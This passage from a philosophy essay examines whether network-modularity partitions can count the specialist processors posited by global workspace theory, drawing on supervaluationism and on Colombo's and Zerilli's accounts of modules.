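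Later statements of the theory are no more exact. Baars and Franklin (2003) assume only that the brain "can be viewed as" a collection of specialised networks, and Dehaene (2026) mentions "a great variety of specialized processors" in lecture slides.

In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) look for conditions for consciousness that apply to both brains and machines. The first is "a set of parallel processing modules". They imagine removing the modules from a conscious system, leaving only the workspace, and report no strong intuition that what remains would be conscious. This is a reason to require some modules, but not any particular number. The number could be very small, since *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) mentions a network of two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent workspace that meets the functional criteria of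 global workspace theory.

None of these formulations gives a number, or a general rule for telling one specialist from two.

### The argument from non-uniqueness

Since a network can have many good partitions, one might argue that nobody can count its specialists:

1. The specialists in a system are its modules.
2. Its modules are the groups in its best partition.
3. No partition is uniquely best.
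4. So there is no fact about how many specialists the system has.

The first step needs evidence about function. Béna and Goodman's modules were well separated but barely specialised, and Filan and colleagues' image classifiers formed clusters even when they had only memorised random labels. An algorithm might also return the workspace as a module, although it is not one of the specialists, because Dehaene and colleagues describe its neurons as "heavily interconnected". They also think these neurons are spread over many brain areas in varying proportions. If so, a partition of whole brain regions would put workspace neurons and processor neurons in the same modules.

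The first step still has some support. Dehaene and colleagues expect each processor to have specific local or medium-range connections that keep its information separate. If they are right, many processors should show up as modules, at least roughly.

Supporters of the theory can reject the second step, because Baars describes processors that contain one another and regroup from task to task, and these cannot all be groups in the same partition. A realist can also reject it, and identify working parts one at a time by intervening on them.

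If "best" means the highest Q at a fixed γ, the third step is false for most of the small networks that Aref and colleagues solved exactly. The step is far more plausible if it means that no partition is best under every reasonable method, or that errors in the data are large enough to change which partition is best.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three, even if they are true, because tied partitions can have the same number of modules. For instance, when a seventh node lies between two triangles, the two best partitions place that node differently, but both have two modules. The third step would therefore have to make the stronger claim that the best partitions differ in their number of modules. The brain data support this claim, since the six methods that Brooks and colleagues applied to children's scans gave very different numbers of modules. But the lack of an exact number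 would not settle whether there is more than one specialist, or more than twenty.

The first two steps of the argument are also needed to get from "the algorithm found twelve modules" to "this brain has twelve specialists". A realist who rejects them to avoid its conclusion can therefore no longer use a partition to count specialists.

### Claims that hold on every acceptable partition

The main reply to the argument is to accept that a network can have many equally good partitions and look for claims that are true on all of them. These claims are objective in the sense that they do not depend on which partition the analyst chooses. Philosophers take a similar approach to vague language, called supervaluationism. For example, there may be no exact number of mountains in Scotland, because it is unclear where some end and others begin, but there is more than one however one reasonably draws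 the boundaries.

The table applies this test to the ring of 24 cliques, using three criteria for acceptable partitions. The first two columns use γ = 1.

| Claim | The two partitions with the highest Q | All 103,682 partitions into single cliques and neighbouring pairs | The best partitions at every γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are exactly 12 modules | passes | fails | fails |
| There are at least 12 modules | passes | passes | fails |
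| There is more than one module | passes | passes | fails |
| Every clique stays together | passes | passes | fails |
| Cliques 1 and 2 share a module | fails | fails | fails |

The claim "exactly 12 modules" passes only if we accept just the partitions with the highest score. If we also accept partitions that score almost as high, it fails, but "more than one module" still passes. Every claim fails in the last column, because the best partition is one module containing the whole ring when γ is below about 0.015 and 120 single-node modules when γ is above 33.

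For the children's brains, the test supports little more than the claim that there is more than one module, since all six methods found at least two in every child. The claim that there are at least ten fails because Louvain and edge removal typically found fewer. Two modules might be enough for a theory that accepts a workspace with two peripheral neurons, provided that the modules are specialists. But two is far fewer than the great variety of processors Dehaene has in mind.

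The test can also be too easy to pass, because a claim that holds on every acceptable partition is only as well supported as the standard for accepting partitions. If a partition needs only a high Q to be acceptable, the claim that a network has more than one module will pass even in random networks, since an undivided network has a Q of 0. Requiring statistical support as well would normally prevent this.

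### Deciding which partitions are acceptable

Critics can reply that if someone has to decide which partitions are acceptable, that person is still making a choice, but of a list of partitions instead of a single one. If the list contains only the top-scoring partitions, it is an objective truth that the ring has exactly 12 modules, but if the undivided ring is added, even the claim that it has more than one module is no longer an objective truth.

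The reply is a serious problem for exact numbers, but less of one for claims that hold under many standards. Suppose the analyst starts with the best partitions of the ring at γ = 1 and gradually accepts lower scores. The claim that there are exactly 12 modules fails after Q drops by only 0.0003, when separating one of the pairs becomes acceptable. The claim that every clique stays together holds until Q has dropped by about 0.01, more than thirty times as far. People who disagree about the cutoff can therefore agree that the cliques belong together.

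The analyst can also choose a standard for reasons unrelated to the number of modules. One option is to accept every partition that could have scored highest if the data contained a realistic number of errors. Another is to fit a block model and accept the partitions that together hold 95% of the posterior probability. Both involve some choice, but an analyst who sets the rule before seeing the partitions cannot adjust it to get a preferred answer.

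These standards concern edges, but a standard for specialists has to concern functions. In *The Explanatory Power of Network Models*, Craver (2016) argues that whether, how and how much network models explain depends on what one wants to explain, how the model applies to the system, and which relations count as explanatory. The same should be true of partitions. A partition that explains why activity spreads slowly between two halves of a brain may not explain why an injury leaves someone unable to name colours.

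If the aim is to explain what a system can do, the groups in a partition must affect what it does. Interventions can then rule out many partitions, whatever the analyst prefers. They still leave some questions open, such as whether the "an" specialist has three neurons or six, but a specialist can exist even if its boundary is uncertain.

The critics are therefore right that the network itself does not determine a list of acceptable partitions, but this does not make all lists equally good. For instance, treating the whole human brain as a single specialist would make it hard to explain why damage to different places has different effects.

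### Network modules in philosophy

Colombo (2013), in *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate*, is more optimistic about what networks can contribute. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about mental modules since Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor listed nine typical features of a module, including speed, a restricted subject matter and limited access to information elsewhere in the mind. He counted only perception, movement and language as modular, not reasoning. Many later authors dropped most of the list and defined modules by functional specialisation, which allowed them to find modules throughout the mind.

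Colombo objects that both definitions are vague. Fodor does not say how restricted a module's subject matter has to be, and the later authors do not say how many functions a mechanism can have before it stops being specialised. The later authors usually start from problems that human ancestors had to solve and look for a module for each. Claims about the distant past are hard to test, so Colombo worries that researchers can propose a module for any task they can imagine.

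Colombo thinks network science offers a precise alternative that starts from data about the brain. Each method gives a definite number of modules. Colombo acknowledges that "these answers are not necessarily the same", but thinks most methods produce coherent results that support one another. Colombo also argues that the analyst's choices are not arbitrary, because they depend on the research question, the available techniques and what is already known about the system.

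This argument convincingly defends the claim that brains are modular. It is less convincing about the number of modules, especially after the comparison of six methods on children's scans came out eleven years later. Colombo's survey includes two studies that each found six modules in the human cortex, one using 998 regions and the other 45. The match is encouraging, but the two studies could still have divided the cortex differently.

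Colombo also does not claim that counting modules is the same as counting specialists. How modular the brain is and how functionally differentiated it is are separate questions, as an example from the psychologist Clark Barrett illustrates. If brains grew because evolution favoured more processing power, they could have become more modular as a by-product of their size, without gaining new specialists. Alternatively, they could have grown because evolution favoured new specialists. The network could look equally modular in both cases, but greater modularity would be evidence of greater specialisation only in the second.

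Colombo suspects that it is a mistake to ask which module is necessary or sufficient for a task, because what a module does depends on its connections with the rest of the system. This is a good warning against inferring a function from a single module, but it seems too strong as a general rule. Shilov and colleagues asked this question about groups of neurons in Llama and sometimes got a clear answer, though their answers depended on context because they left much of the model running.

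Zerilli (2021) sets a stricter standard in *Modules Reconsidered*, where a module must be dissociable, or separable from the rest. The only likely candidate in the brain is something like a cortical column, a small vertical group of neurons in the cortex. Even a column might not qualify, because the surrounding network could prevent it from reliably turning the same inputs into the same outputs. By this standard, the 7 or 17 networks of Yeo and colleagues are probably much too large to be modules, and the brain could have a vast number of modules or none.

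Partitions may be more useful for suggesting specialists than for counting them. *Exploring modularity in biological networks* argues that network models are often used to explore, for example by opening new directions of research or providing ways to pick out important features of a phenomenon. Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm this way, to find candidates for their interventions.
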